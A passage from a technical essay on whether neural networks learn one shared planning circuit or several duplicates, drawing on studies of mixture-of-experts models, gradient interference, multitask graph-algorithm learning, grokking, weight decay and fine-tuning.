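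Training may not find such arrangements either. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the constructions generally rely on sparse weights, with nearly all connections at or near zero, to protect each neuron from irrelevant inputs. But Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored many models in a single set of weights and trained each for thousands of steps without much interference. Their method was designed to do this, so it shows that one set of weights has room for many models but leaves open whether ordinary training would use that room.

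Superposition relieves a shortage of neurons, but every extra planner still uses weights. In a large model, weights may not be scarce enough to force planners to merge. Ten planners of 1 million parameters each would take up 0.01% of a model with 100 billion. Those weights could do other work, so keeping the planners separate makes the loss slightly worse elsewhere, but that is a much weaker pressure to merge than running out of capacity.

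### Experts that learn the same things

In mixture-of-experts models, the architecture itself causes duplication. These models replace each large MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A model can then have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. But an expert's knowledge is available only for the tokens sent to it. If tokens sent to different experts all need the same basic grammar, each expert has to learn its own copy.

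*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) added shared experts to deal with this. They process every token, so they can hold common knowledge once and leave the other experts free to specialise. When the researchers switched off the shared expert in a trained model and used one more ordinary expert instead, the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414 with the same amount of computation. The ordinary experts evidently lacked something the shared one had. But this doesn't show how much they would have duplicated without it, because they had trained alongside it and never needed to learn what it supplied.

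Later designers have disagreed about whether to include shared experts. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, has one shared expert and 256 ordinary ones in each mixture-of-experts layer, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 2025 dropped the shared experts used by their predecessors. In both designs, the attention layers and the rest of the network still process every token, so common knowledge can also be stored there. A planner that formed inside the experts would be harder to share across all tasks, because the router would have to send tokens from maze, delivery and meeting problems to the same few experts.

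## When does interference keep search circuits apart?

Sharing a planner risks interference, so a network might do better with several planners even if it could easily learn a shared one. Weight changes can cause interference in any network that learns several tasks. Interference during a forward pass matters mainly when a network has to do two jobs at once.

### How a step on one task changes another

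A gradient lists the slope of a task's loss for each weight. A gradient descent step on task A moves the weights by −η·g_A, where η is the step size and g_A is A's gradient. To find the effect on task B, we multiply each weight's movement by the slope of B's loss for that weight, and add up the results:

change in B's loss ≈ −η (g_A · g_B).

The approximation holds for small steps. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) measures interference the same way, by how fast one example's loss changes after an update on another.

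Suppose a shared planner has just two weights, the maze gradient is (3, 1) and η is 0.01. A step on mazes moves the weights by (−0.03, −0.01). If the delivery gradient is (2, −1), the dot product is 6 − 1 = 5, so the maze step lowers the delivery loss by 0.05. If the meeting gradient is (−2, 4), the dot product is −6 + 4 = −2, and the same step raises the meeting loss by 0.02.

That conflict would slow learning without stopping it. A joint step on mazes and meetings uses the sum of their gradients, (1, 5), and lowers the maze loss by 0.08 and the meeting loss by 0.18. Separate steps would have lowered them by 0.10 and 0.20. Sharing blocks learning when the gradients cancel, as (3, 1) and (−3, −1) do, because the joint step is then zero. Both tasks still have errors that training could fix if each task had its own copy of the two weights.

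When a shared circuit serves two tasks poorly, both tasks have errors, and adjusting the weights that only one task uses can help reduce that task's errors. This pushes training to separate the circuits. Two separate circuits that both work don't produce such errors, so there is no similar pressure to merge them.

Conflict is more likely between dissimilar tasks. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* argues that two examples tend to have compatible gradients when both their inputs and their targets are close. Mazes and calendars differ in both, at least before any routing has formed. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposes adding a term, absent from the ordinary loss, that rewards large dot products between examples' gradients. This would encourage a network to share weights where gradients align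 and use separate weights where they conflict.

### Conflict in language models

*Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found little conflict between gradients from different tasks during instruction tuning, in which a model trains on requests paired with good answers. Most parameters received gradients of the same sign from different tasks, and only a small fraction received both signs. But counting signs ignores the size of the gradients, so a few large conflicts could outweigh many small agreements.

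Interference also depends on the training method. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds that gradients from different tasks are nearly at right angles under reinforcement learning, and that interference is much larger under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce answers written for it. According to the paper, reinforcement learning updates depend only on the differences between the model's own attempts at a problem, and those differences are limited. Supervised answers can be far from anything the model would write, so they require large changes that overlap across tasks.

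When the dot product of two tasks' gradients is near zero, training on one task neither harms nor helps the other. But an average over the whole model can hide conflict in particular circuits. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on several domains. The gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed nearly at right angles throughout, yet performance in mathematics later fell. When the researchers split the gradients by layer and module, they found that the gradients consistently conflicted in some attention and MLP modules and consistently agreed in others. A whole-model average could also hide a conflict inside a shared planner.

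### Twelve graph algorithms in one network

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning*, studied interference among tasks that include search algorithms. They trained networks to imitate twelve standard algorithms on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The networks had to predict each algorithm's steps as well as its final answer. The training graphs had 16 nodes and the test graphs 64.

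Breadth-first search explores everything near the start before going further out, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it can and then backtracks. In one of the paper's examples, both searches start at node 1, which connects to nodes 2 and 3. Node 2 also connects to 4 and 5, and node 5 also connects to 3 and 4. At each step, the network has to label the newly reached node with its predecessor, the node the search came from.

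| Step | Breadth-first search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaches 2 from 1 | Reaches 2 from 1 |
| 2 | Reaches 3 from 1 | Reaches 4 from 2 |
| 3 | Reaches 4 from 2 | Reaches 5 from 4 |
| 4 | Reaches 5 from 2 | Reaches 3 from 5 |

After step 1, the graph and all the labels are the same for both algorithms, but one must go to node 3 next and the other to node 4. If the network's activations don't also indicate which algorithm to run, the same weights receive contradictory corrections for the same input.

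A third algorithm, Bellman-Ford, finds shortest routes by repeatedly checking whether any edge gives a shorter route to a node. On this small graph, its labels match breadth-first search's at every step. Across the training graphs, the two algorithms share 75% of their labels, while depth-first search shares about 30% with each.

A programmer could write breadth-first and depth-first search as one routine, because both keep a list of nodes waiting to be explored and can differ only in whether they take the oldest or the newest entry. The question is whether training a network on both makes it better or worse at them.

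Li and colleagues compared a separate network for each algorithm, one network shared by all twelve, and a branching network, in which algorithms share early layers and then divide into groups. The scores below, out of 100, are for edge transformers, which keep a representation of each pair of nodes.

| Algorithm | What it finds | Separate | Shared | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Reachable nodes, nearest first | 99.7 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
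| Depth-first search | Reachable nodes, one path at a time | 65.6 | 51.4 | 42.6 |
| Topological sort | An order that respects prerequisites | 98.7 | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| Articulation points | Nodes whose removal splits the graph | 93.0 | 96.4 | 98.1 |
| Bridges | Edges whose removal splits the graph | 91.9 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Kosaraju | Groups of nodes that can all reach each other | 65.8 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
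| Kruskal | Cheapest set of edges joining all nodes | 84.0 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| Prim | The same, growing outward from one node | 93.0 | 71.9 | 92.8 |
| Dijkstra | Shortest routes from one node | 91.9 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| Bellman-Ford | Shortest routes from one node | 89.9 | 90.3 | 96.7 |
| DAG shortest paths | Shortest routes in a graph without loops | 97.6 | 96.1 | 99.0 |
| Floyd-Warshall | Shortest routes between all pairs | 61.5 | 76.9 | 82.8 |
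| Average given in the paper | | 86.0 | 83.6 | 87.3 |

The twelve shared scores average 84.8, not 83.6, so full sharing lowered the average by between 1.2 and 2.4 points. The loss came mainly from two algorithms: depth-first search fell from 65.6 to 51.4, and Prim's algorithm fell from 93.0 to 71.9. Seven of the twelve improved, including Floyd-Warshall, which rose from 61.5 to 76.9. Without depth-first search and Prim's algorithm, sharing raised the average by 2 points.

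One shared network has less total capacity than twelve separate ones, which might explain part of the loss. Li and colleagues used performance on validation graphs to choose the size of the networks they compared against, which makes a shortage of capacity less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A single shared network could also have formed separate circuits for depth-first search and Prim. Both algorithms lost accuracy, so it either did not do so or separated them incompletely. This may be because the network was tested on graphs four times as large as those it was trained on. If it already did well on the small graphs, gradient descent had little error left to reduce, even though the network's compromise between the two algorithms would fail on larger graphs.

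### Which algorithms ended up together

To build the branching network, Li and colleagues estimated how well each algorithm does when it trains alongside each of the others. They trained one network on all the algorithms and used its gradients to predict the results, with a first-order approximation like the one in the interference formula, because training a separate network on each of hundreds of small combinations would have been slow. They then grouped compatible algorithms at each layer, starting from the first.

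Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford were grouped together, as expected from their shared labels. Five related algorithms, including topological sort and DAG shortest paths, were grouped with depth-first search. Prim joined Dijkstra, and Kruskal joined Floyd-Warshall. Moving algorithms between branches, such as by swapping Kruskal with breadth-first search, lowered test scores by more than 2%.

Prim's results depended heavily on which algorithm it was paired with. Prim and Dijkstra both grow a tree outward from one node. Prim adds the lowest-weight edge that leads to a new node, while Dijkstra adds the new node with the shortest total route from the start. When the branching network learned these two together, Prim recovered almost all the accuracy it had lost, and Dijkstra scored 6.8 points higher than it did alone. But the pair still interfered in another experiment, where a single graph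 neural network that learned both algorithms needed more training examples to reach 1% error than networks that learned one each.

With branching, depth-first search's accuracy fell further, to 42.6. The four other methods that shared selectively left it below 40, so it kept its accuracy only when it had a separate network. Li and colleagues suspect that depth-first search is hard to learn because it takes more steps and small errors grow more from one step to the next. That would help to explain its low score even in a separate network, but not why it did so poorly when it shared a network with the algorithms most closely related to it.

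The tree was also far from fully shared. Its last layer had ten groups for twelve algorithms, so most algorithms had a final layer to themselves. Shi and colleagues' arithmetic networks showed a similar pattern, with sharing remaining mainly in early layers. In both cases, algorithms that share a few layers and then separate do not have a complete planner in common.

How much two algorithms interfere also depends on the kind of network and how it represents them. With simpler message-passing networks, in which nodes repeatedly exchange information with other nodes, separate networks averaged 75.2, the shared network 71.6 and the branching network 74.6. Prim and Floyd-Warshall, the two algorithms that changed most in the edge transformer, behaved quite differently here. Full sharing barely affected Prim, which rose from 53.8 to 54.3, but it lowered Floyd-Warshall from 69.4 to 62.5.

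Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for partial sharing when they described the graphs in words and adapted a small language model to all twelve algorithms. Average accuracy was 69.4% with one set of added weights shared by all the algorithms and 73.3% when the added weights branched. Both versions kept the same underlying model, so the experiment tested sharing only in the added weights.

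### Thirty algorithms and one processor

Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, had earlier trained one network on all thirty algorithms in the same benchmark, including sorting, string matching and geometry as well as graph search. Each algorithm had its own encoder and decoder to route data into and out of a single shared processor, which carried out one step at a time. On average, this network matched networks trained on one algorithm each, and it beat them on several algorithms.

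Ibarz and colleagues were more optimistic because they attributed much of the difficulty to unstable training, which can be fixed, rather than to a basic incompatibility between algorithms. The networks use their predictions as inputs for the next step, so errors can grow over a run and produce enormous gradients. If this instability makes an algorithm hard to train alone, it causes more trouble when the algorithm is trained with others.

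This may be because the dot product in the interference formula depends on the length of each gradient as well as the angle between them. Suppose an unstable task has a gradient of length 100, another task has a gradient of length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.1. A step on the unstable task raises the other task's loss by 10η. Capping gradients at length 1, as Ibarz and colleagues did, reduces that increase to 0.1η without changing the angle.

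They also reduced the initial weights in encoders that read raw numbers, and trained the network on its own predicted steps instead of sometimes supplying the correct ones. Splitting long runs into 16-step chunks improved the shared network by another large margin, and only Bellman-Ford got worse. Chunking changed the weight of intermediate steps relative to final answers in the loss, so the balance between tasks evidently matters too. A gate that let the processor leave nodes unchanged helped the specialists but harmed the shared network.

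The two studies' findings differ less than their averages do. Ibarz and colleagues also found that some algorithms gained from sharing and others lost, and a loss as large as the one for Prim's algorithm can go unnoticed in an average. Their result is good evidence that one set of weights can run very different algorithms, but weaker evidence that these algorithms share a routine, because they imposed the common processor, as Drakulic and colleagues did with their backbone. The benchmark also supplies every problem as a graph, which makes the routing easier to learn.

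### Two jobs at once

Interference can also occur when the weights are fixed. If a maze problem and a calendar problem reach a shared planner at the same time, their activations mix, and the planner may solve neither. The cognitive scientists Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen and their colleagues have studied this kind of interference to explain why people struggle to do two demanding tasks at once.

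In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues illustrate interference with a network that receives a colour word printed in coloured ink. It can respond to the ink or the word, by speaking or pressing a button, which makes four tasks. In the compact version, speech and buttons share one set of hidden units for the ink and another for the word. Suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink, and the network has to say the ink colour while pressing the button for the word. Both sets of hidden units must be active, and each sends its signal to both outputs. Speech and buttons therefore each receive red and green, and the network can't match each signal to the correct output.

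A version with dedicated hidden units for each task avoids this problem but needs eight hidden units instead of four. Musslick and colleagues compare the choice to one between overpasses, which let traffic flow independently, and cheaper crossings, which need signals to prevent collisions. In a network with a shared planner, the routing would have to act like those signals and prevent interference between tasks.

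A larger network can't necessarily run many more tasks at once. In earlier simulations that Musslick and colleagues describe, each task's pathway overlapped with 20% of the others. In one model, the best number of tasks to run at once levelled off below 14, even as the number of pathways rose to 1,000. The simulations assumed that overlapping tasks would conflict 75% of the time, so the limit would be looser for tasks that conflict less often.

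The ability to run tasks together has a cost in training time, because it gives up part of the speed advantage of shared pathways. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, derived the trade-off for a simplified network with M inputs and M outputs:

t² ∝ Q/M.

Here t is the number of training steps and Q is the number of tasks the network can run at once. A network that can run four tasks at once takes twice as long to learn as one that can run only one. In simulations with ordinary nonlinear networks, those whose tasks shared more input features learned more similar representations and were worse at doing two tasks at once.

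### When the network does one task at a time

A network has a reason to avoid this kind of interference only if its training includes simultaneous tasks. Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, using a simulated drone flying over the sea. The drone's network received a GPS position and a camera image, and could report either where an object was or what it was. Some networks trained on one task at a time, while others spent up to 90% of their training doing two at once. All started with a strong bias toward sharing.

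The more often a network trained on two tasks together, the more its representations separated and the more slowly it learned. Separation was strongest in the later layers, perhaps because those layers contribute most directly to collisions at the output. When a network trained on one task at a time, no collisions occurred, so nothing pushed the representations apart. This kind of interference therefore wouldn't keep two planners separate in a network that solves a maze in one forward pass and schedules a meeting in another.

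Interference can still matter when a single task comes with distracting information. A person who only has to name the ink colour of a word can still be slowed by the word's meaning. A prompt might contain both a maze and a calendar but ask only about the maze. A shared planner would need routing that blocks the calendar information, while a dedicated maze planner might never receive it.

A single task can also contain two planning problems. For example, a delivery round with promised arrival times requires both a route and a timetable. Two planners could work on these in the same layers at the same time, although each would add some noise to the other if they were in superposition. A single planner would have to solve one problem first and the other in later layers or in another forward pass.

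Transformers are partly protected from interference, because a maze and a calendar at different positions in the text do not mix until attention combines them. This is similar to running several copies of a network side by side, which Ravi and colleagues mention as a way around the limit, though the copies take more memory and computation. Collisions should therefore be most likely when a transformer needs two plans at the same position and layer.

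## Can gradient descent merge two copies that already work?

Suppose that after early training, a network has one planner for mazes and another for deliveries, and both work well. To merge them, gradient descent would first have to build connections that send delivery problems to the maze planner, and then let the old delivery planner shrink. The first step is harder because a network that already solves delivery problems gains almost nothing from a second way of solving them.

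### Too little error to build a route

Let y be the correct output on a delivery problem and c the delivery planner's contribution. A new route through the maze planner would add u·m·v, where u is the weight that carries the problem in, m is the strength of the maze planner's middle layers, and v is the weight that carries the plan out. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent pushes u upward at a rate of

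(y − c − umv) · m · v.

The term in brackets is the remaining error, which is close to zero once the delivery planner works. Before the route exists, u and v are also close to zero. The gradient for u is the error times v, and the gradient for v is the error times u, so each is the product of two tiny numbers.

A little error does remain, because weight decay keeps the delivery planner's weights slightly below their ideal size. In the earlier example, four weights of about 2 each multiply a signal by about 16. With an L2 penalty at λ = 0.1, that chain settles with its output 0.025 too small. The maze planner's two middle weights multiply to 4, so this error makes a weak route through them grow at a rate of 0.025 × 4 = 0.1 per unit of training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). Decay shrinks the route at the same rate, so when the two planners are equally strong, the route neither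 grows nor shrinks. If the maze planner's middle weights multiplied to 6 instead, the route would grow, but at a learning rate of 0.0003 it would need about 150,000 steps to become ten times stronger.

This toy case favors merging because it represents a delivery problem as a single number that the maze planner can use without translation. If the translation were only half finished, strengthening the route could even raise the loss. Adam enlarges small gradients, which could strengthen a useful route faster, but when the error is this small, the gradient is mostly random variation between batches.

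### How long an unused planner lasts

If the network does somehow build the route, the delivery planner has nothing left to do, and weight decay can remove it. Each step multiplies an unused weight by 1 − γλ. With a learning rate γ of 0.0003 and a decay λ of 0.1, the weight halves in

ln 2 / (0.0003 × 0.1) ≈ 23,000 steps.

The planner weakens faster than its weights shrink, because its strength depends on their product. When each weight in a four-weight chain has halved, the chain has one-sixteenth of its original strength. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, which slows the weakening. Over 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0003, an unused weight would shrink to 5% of its original size. If the learning rate instead fell steadily to zero over those steps, the weight would shrink to 22%.

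While the network still uses the delivery planner, the gradient restores any strength the planner loses to weight decay. Weight decay therefore removes a copy only once another part of the network performs the same function.

### Grokking replaces one working circuit with another

The best evidence that gradient descent can replace a working circuit comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Long after reaching perfect training accuracy, it learns a general method and starts to get new examples right.

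Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to differences in efficiency, which is how much output a circuit produces for a given weight norm. The usual classification loss keeps falling after the network gets every training answer right, because larger output scores make its predictions more confident. Larger scores need larger weights, which weight decay opposes. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening a less efficient one. The general circuit is more efficient, but it takes over late because it is slower to learn.

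In their mathematical model, a circuit at strength w has a norm of P·w^(1/κ), where a smaller P means a more efficient circuit and κ plays the role of the number of layers. Suppose several circuits give identical outputs on the training data. Under an L2 penalty, if κ is at least 2, the solution with the lowest loss uses only the most efficient circuits. If κ is below 2, every circuit survives, with a strength proportional to

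P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

Varma and colleagues simulated a case with κ = 1.2, in which the memorising circuit had twice the norm of the general one. The exponent is then −3, so the general circuit should end up eight times as strong. They made the general circuit slow to learn by giving one of its two weights a tiny initial value, which also holds back the new route in the delivery example. The general circuit began to grow noticeably only after about 2,500 steps, and it never grew when they made it the less efficient of the two.

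Varma and colleagues' experiments on real networks support the explanation. Memorising more examples required a larger weight norm, while the general circuit's norm did not depend on the number of examples, so memorising should be more efficient below some critical amount of data. When they continued training a network that had already learned the general method on a small enough subset of the data, it went back to memorising. Gradient descent can therefore replace either kind of working circuit with the other. The theory assumes an L2 penalty in the loss, but they trained the networks with AdamW, so AdamW's weight decay can apparently favour efficient circuits too, in at least some small networks. Grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, so they accept that their account is incomplete.

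Replacement is slow, and the time it takes roughly follows the time unused weights take to fade. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, with a learning rate of 0.001. The table compares the average time until addition generalised with the calculated time for an unused weight to halve.

| Weight decay | Steps for an unused weight to halve | Steps until addition generalised | Number of halving times |
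|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 690 | 13,333 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1,390 | 16,267 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 2,310 | 28,467 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 3,470 | 45,167 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 6,930 | 97,967 | 14 |

Without weight decay, the networks did not generalise within the training budget. If replacement also took 12 to 14 halving times at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, it would need roughly 300,000 steps, six times the length of the GPT-2 runs in which D'Angelo and colleagues tested weight decay. This is a long extrapolation from small networks, but it suggests that even favourable replacements could be unfinished when training stops.

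### Two general planners are a harder case

In grokking, the memorising circuit and the general circuit take the same inputs and write to the same outputs, so each can take over some of the other's work without new routing. The same would be true of two redundant maze planners, so the efficiency argument applies to them fairly directly. It would not be true of a maze planner and a delivery planner, because the maze planner contributes nothing useful to deliveries until the network has built the routing to use it there.

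Memorisation also becomes less efficient as the training set grows, so more data increases the advantage of replacing it. But a delivery planner that already handles new deliveries needs no extra weight to handle more of them, so the saving from merging stays about the same however many examples the developers add.

Evenly matched circuits can coexist for a very long time even when they serve the same task. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks with slightly more data than their estimate of the critical amount, hoping that chance would make the memorising and general circuits equally efficient in some of them. At least six networks ended with a mixture of both, and many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

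*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a related case. A transformer learns to use examples in its input, then switches to a strategy that relies more on information stored in its weights. When the researchers changed the data so that the second strategy no longer had a long-run advantage, the network kept the strategy it had learned faster. A network with two good planners may similarly keep both if merging them offers only a slight advantage.

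Xu's networks bear more directly on merging because addition and multiplication shared every layer except the final readouts. The two readouts stayed nearly at right angles throughout training, as two unrelated sets of random weights would. Xu did not isolate the circuit for each task, so it is still unclear whether the two tasks shared a circuit in the layers below.

### What gradient noise does to duplicates

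Random variation between batches can also simplify a network. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, start from the fact that ordinary gradient descent can't leave certain states. If two units in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. With most common activation functions, a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero.

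Noise can draw weights into these states because it weakens as they get closer, so it acts like random multiplication. Suppose the distance between two units is equally likely to grow or shrink by 50% at each step. The average change is zero, but one step of each kind turns a distance of 1 into 0.75, and over many steps the distance almost always shrinks toward zero. In one dimension, a state attracts the weights if

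L″ + ½D″ > 0,

where L″ is the curvature of the loss at that state and D″ is the curvature of the noise strength. A large enough D″ can pull the weights in even when L″ is negative, which means that the loss would fall if they moved away. D is proportional to the learning rate, so higher learning rates strengthen the pull.

Chen and colleagues found large clusters of nearly identical neurons in several layers of two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. This is good evidence that noise can simplify a network, but the merging is limited because it makes duplicate neurons more alike without removing them. The noise also pulls together only weights that are already close. A maze planner and a delivery planner read different inputs and write to different outputs, so their units' weights would not normally start close enough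 to merge.

Collapse toward zero could even hinder merging. The first weights of a new route are small and receive little useful gradient, and under these conditions noise tends to push a unit to zero. A stray connection from deliveries into the maze planner might therefore disappear before it became useful. This is an inference from their theory, which covers ordinary gradient descent and not Adam.

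### Duplicates that survive training

Weight decay sometimes accompanies more redundancy. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept random groups of neurons from the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers and switched off the rest. Groups above a certain size fitted the training data almost perfectly on their own. In one network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, about 100 of the layer's 512 neurons were enough, so the layer held roughly five versions of the same information. Doimo and colleagues call these groups clones. The clones differ only by small, independent errors, so averaging over them makes the network more accurate on new images, much as averaging repeated measurements gives a more accurate estimate.

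Clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training data. Without decay, even very wide networks did not form them. This is consistent with the argument that decay penalizes copies, because redundant copies raise an L2 penalty only when they have more than two layers. The clones sit in the last hidden layer and share the layers before it, so only the weights into and out of that layer are duplicated.

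Doimo and colleagues found no clones in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Even their largest network still misclassified about 8% of the training images. Language models also still make errors on their training text, so they may have less room for this kind of redundancy.

Studies of damaged language models seem to offer more direct evidence of surviving copies. Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads in GPT-2 small by comparing how much each head mattered before and after removing the three main heads for writing a name. Their method separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that looked only at the undamaged model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups, so the compensation is specific to the circuit they removed. In *Explorations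 of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found compensation in several model families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes it overcorrected, which is hard to explain if the backup is an exact copy.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that many apparent backups are not backups. They gradually weakened a main component's signal, rather than deleting it, while the model judged whether statements were true. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. But of 81 later components in four language models, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, along a straight line that included the undamaged model. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights, which partly oppose the main component. When the main signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, so the output falls by less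 than expected.

In the GPT-2 small circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test behaved this way, and all seven were counterweights. So some of the best-known examples of redundancy may be circuits with a different job. Some circuits also lack an obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after the main circuit for recognising living things was removed from four models, the same search found no strong, compact replacement, though a replacement could have been spread over many components.

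The evidence from damaged models is therefore weaker support for persistent copies than it first appears. Doimo and colleagues' clones are a stronger example, but they hold copies of features for a single task, so they are little evidence of whether two planners for different tasks would stay separate.

### Fine-tuning as a local fix

Much of a language model's later training is fine-tuning, which adapts a model that already has many abilities. Any merging at this stage would have to come from small changes. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning usually leaves an existing ability in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over it.

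In one experiment, a small transformer first learned to count the letter a in strings, with very little practice at counting b. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one, and tests of its internals suggest that it did. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a. When the original training had included plenty of practice with b, fine-tuning mainly strengthened that skill and left the ability to count a intact.

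Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern in small models that write stories. They fine-tuned two of them until only 12% of their stories had plot twists, no more than for a model that had never learned to write twists. The old ability had evidently survived. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the two models used them in 56% and 44% of stories, compared with 31% for the model learning them for the first time.

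A wrapper is a local fix, and whether it leads to sharing depends on which planners the network already has. If a model has a maze planner but can't yet plan deliveries, it makes many delivery errors, and a thin wrapper over the maze planner may be the quickest way to reduce them. Both tasks would then share one planner. If the model already has a delivery planner, a small correction to that planner would leave both planners in place.

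Reinforcement learning also seems to make small changes, though researchers disagree about how to describe them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, spread across nearly all layers. Supervised fine-tuning changed most of the weights. When the researchers repeated two of the reinforcement learning runs and let only the previously changed weights change, they got almost exactly the same models.

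Much of this apparent selectivity comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a gradient at each step of reinforcement learning. But models usually run in bfloat16, which can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.03 would have to move in the same direction for about 39 steps before its rounded value changed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate, but separate runs from the same starting model still tended to change weights in the same places. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most of the changes are in the middle layers and that different runs take different shortcuts, so the location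 of the changes is less certain than their small size.

Adjusting a few numbers can greatly improve a model's reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers in a Qwen2.5 model with about 7.6 billion parameters. Each number controls a fixed pattern of changes across many weights. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the improvement from training every weight. Thirteen numbers can hardly specify a new planner, so the training must have helped the model make better use of abilities it already had.

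At these learning rates, weight decay removes almost nothing during reinforcement learning. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.000003, an unused weight takes 2.3 million steps to halve. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. Over 8,000 steps, an unused weight would lose about 0.2% of its size. A model that starts reinforcement learning with separate maze and delivery planners will probably still have both at the end.

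A planner that is already shared also tends to stay shared. If one planner serves mazes, deliveries and meetings, developers can fine-tune the model on mazes and correct its mistakes through small changes to the maze routing, while the other two tasks keep using the planner as before. Supervised fine-tuning is riskier than reinforcement learning because it changes most of the weights and could alter the planner itself. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning largely preserved the main structure of the pretrained weight matrices, whereas supervised fine-tuning distorted it.

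## Can one routine serve every step of a search?

A network that learns only one task can still end up with duplicate planning circuits. A search repeats the same kind of step, and an ordinary network can't run the same weights twice in a row within one forward pass. If each step depends on the result of the previous one, the network needs another copy of the circuit in a later layer. Weight decay can't remove that copy, because the search fails without it.

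### A loop that the network has to write out

In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) argued that larger networks can be simpler than smaller ones in an important sense. Among networks that fit their training data perfectly, the larger ones often do better on new data. He attributed this to training's bias toward simple functions, and thought it strengthened the compression argument for learned search.

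A commenter on the post objects that this compression depends on loops. A programmer writes the body of a loop once, and the computer can run it repeatedly. In a basic feedforward network, each weight acts once per forward pass, so training has to build every round of the loop separately. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, but it does so in parallel, and a layer's output never returns to that layer during the pass. The commenter makes an exception for recurrent networks.

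*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post, makes the same argument at greater length. It adds that gradient descent is unlikely to produce a coordinated series of matching circuits, because each weight change has to reduce the loss by itself. This would be a serious obstacle if the steps of a search were useless until all of them were in place, but a reply to the post points out that training will reinforce a single step if that step reduces the loss by itself. A maze network that looks one junction ahead should make fewer mistakes than one that doesn't look ahead, and another copy of the step in a later layer can then reduce the remaining errors.

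John Maxwell, replying to Hubinger, distinguished between a function that could be compressed and one that training has compressed. A network with ten identical layers could be compressed, but it still holds ten sets of weights.

This limits Wentworth's argument that recursion favours one reusable routine. Suppose a delivery problem needs a route, then a timetable based on that route, then a revised route. If the route planner occupies layers 10 to 15 and the timetable planner layers 16 to 21, the revision needs another route planner above layer 21. The number of planning steps is also limited. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* describes a hypothetical network with at most 50 steps in sequence. If each planning step took five of those steps, the network could fit ten planning steps.

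Copies across depth also affect how much a network saves by sharing a planner between tasks. The three planners in the earlier example have 1 million parameters each, and each could consist of ten copies of a 100,000-parameter step.

| Arrangement for three tasks | Parameters without a loop | Parameters with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate planners | 3 million | 300,000 |
| One shared planner and three 100,000-parameter adapters | 1.3 million | 400,000 |

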